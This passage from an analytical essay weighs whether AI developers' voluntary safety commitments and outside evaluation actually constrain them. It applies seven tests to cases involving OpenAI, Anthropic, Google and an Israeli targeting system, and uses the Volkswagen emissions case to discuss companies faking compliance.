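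OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz pointed out, did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI thus departed from that promise without acknowledging it, although it could still keep the promise later. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If access becomes much wider then, the pilot was probably a first step, but if OpenAI repeats the same terms, Korbak was probably right.

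Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's version can work. METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners if it dislikes their conclusions. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Until a law protects evaluators, the best evidence would be one that publishes something seriously damaging and keeps its access.

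Anthropic changed its position on outside review considerably during 2026. When it rewrote its policy in February, it argued that broader outside review was not feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. By October Anthropic had made such a commitment. No law required it to, although the summer's incidents had given it a strong reason to look trustworthy.

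### Who would have behaved well anyway?

None of the seven tests deals fully with screening. Suppose there is a third group of 100 companies that would behave the same way without any commitment. If 30 per cent of them also show costly restraint, 65 companies show it in total, of which 30 are constrained by their commitment, 30 would have shown it anyway and 5 are complying ritually. The chance that a company showing restraint is complying ritually is then 8 per cent, but the chance that its commitment changed its behaviour is still only 46 per cent.

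To distinguish companies constrained by a commitment from those that were already careful, we need to compare them with companies that made no commitment, both before and after the others made theirs. Suppose the share of signatories using outside auditors rises from 50 to 90 per cent after they sign an accord, while the share among other developers rises from 20 to 45 per cent. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 45, so the accord can account for at most about 15 points, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Comparing the groups only after the signing would overstate the effect as 45 points.

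Improvement after signing doesn't show that an accord constrains companies if they sign because they are about to improve. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews before it signed the White House Accord, so hiring an auditor by the December deadline would be weak evidence that the accord constrained it. Hiring one would be much stronger evidence from a company that had always refused outside review.

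Researchers would learn more if something outside the companies' control determined which of them had to make a promise. California's SB 53 comes close, because it requires frameworks only from developers above a certain revenue. Companies just above and just below that threshold should be similar in other respects. But very few frontier developers are near it, and the comparison would measure the effect of a law rather than a voluntary commitment.

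It also helps to compare a company's behaviour before and after it withdraws a promise. If the behaviour stays the same, the promise may not have constrained it much. Anthropic's delay in November, after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, fits the view that the company would have been careful anyway. It also fits the view that its staff and critics still expected restraint, in which case the norm outlasted the written promise.

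### The tests applied to four cases

| Test | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, 2026 policy rewrite | OpenAI, Astra | Israel, Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs borne | None visible | None from the rewrite | Paused training, extra monitoring | Very little, if reviews took 20 seconds |
| Timing of rule changes | No change; exception claimed after release | Loosened before it bound | Revision announced during first Critical case, probably stricter | Unknown |
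| Internal reasons | Unknown | Partly match | Unknown | Unknown; officers dispute the account of practice |
| Exceptions | Broad; view of rivals' use unknown | Broad, but open to any developer | None claimed | None claimed |
| Repair | Yes, by the next major model | No breach to repair | Yes, wider monitoring | Unknown |
| Outside access | Some testing; right to publish unknown | Limited then, much wider since October | Four assessors, but only after release | None known |
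| Penalties | Public criticism; losses unknown | Lost trust among some safety researchers | Lawsuit over the July attack; lost sales unknown | Foreign criticism; effect unknown |

The Astra case offers the best evidence of constraint, even allowing for the effect of the July attack. Google's later conduct was better than its excuse suggested. The evidence on Anthropic's rewrite is more mixed, because Anthropic was candid about the change but also used it to remove a possible future burden.

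Most entries in the column for Israel are unknown. These should not count as failures, because an army would keep its targeting procedures secret whether or not it followed its own directives. The officers' accounts are the only direct evidence of practice, and they point towards ritual compliance.

A count of the favourable entries would be a misleading score, because the tests may not be independent. If seven independent tests each doubled the odds of constraint, an observer who started at even odds would end up more than 99 per cent confident of it. But a company with a large safety staff and a good press office might pass all seven for that same reason. In the extreme case, the seven would amount to a single test, and the observer should be only 67 per cent confident.

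### What if a company fakes the tests?

The main objection to any published list of tests is that a company can study it and produce the right behaviour. From about 2009, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy because they measured emissions while driving.

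A defender of the tests can reply that a company that imitates compliance thoroughly enough is complying. If Volkswagen had left its emissions controls on all the time for fear of road tests, the air would have been just as clean as if its managers had cared about pollution. Behavioural constraint depends on what a company does differently because of a norm, so a developer that holds back every dangerous model purely to impress regulators can still count as constrained.

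This reply works best when the test measures the conduct that the norm demands, such as delaying a release or protecting model weights. It works poorly for indirect signs, because a company can easily fill its internal messages with the right reasons without making anyone safer. Evaluators can make imitation harder by choosing which training runs to examine and not announcing their choices, as the West Virginia researchers did when they tested the cars on the road.

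Imitation may also stop when it becomes too expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gives up 2 units of profit on each of five occasions to build a reputation for restraint, then breaks its word over a model worth 100 units. Its earlier restraint, which cost 10 units in all, would have been a good investment. Until it broke its word, it would have passed every test, just as a sincere company would have.

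The size of a sacrifice should be judged against what the norm might eventually require. Karnofsky had feared that the old promise could require a pause lasting years, and Anthropic's six-week delay is only about 6 per cent as long as a two-year pause.
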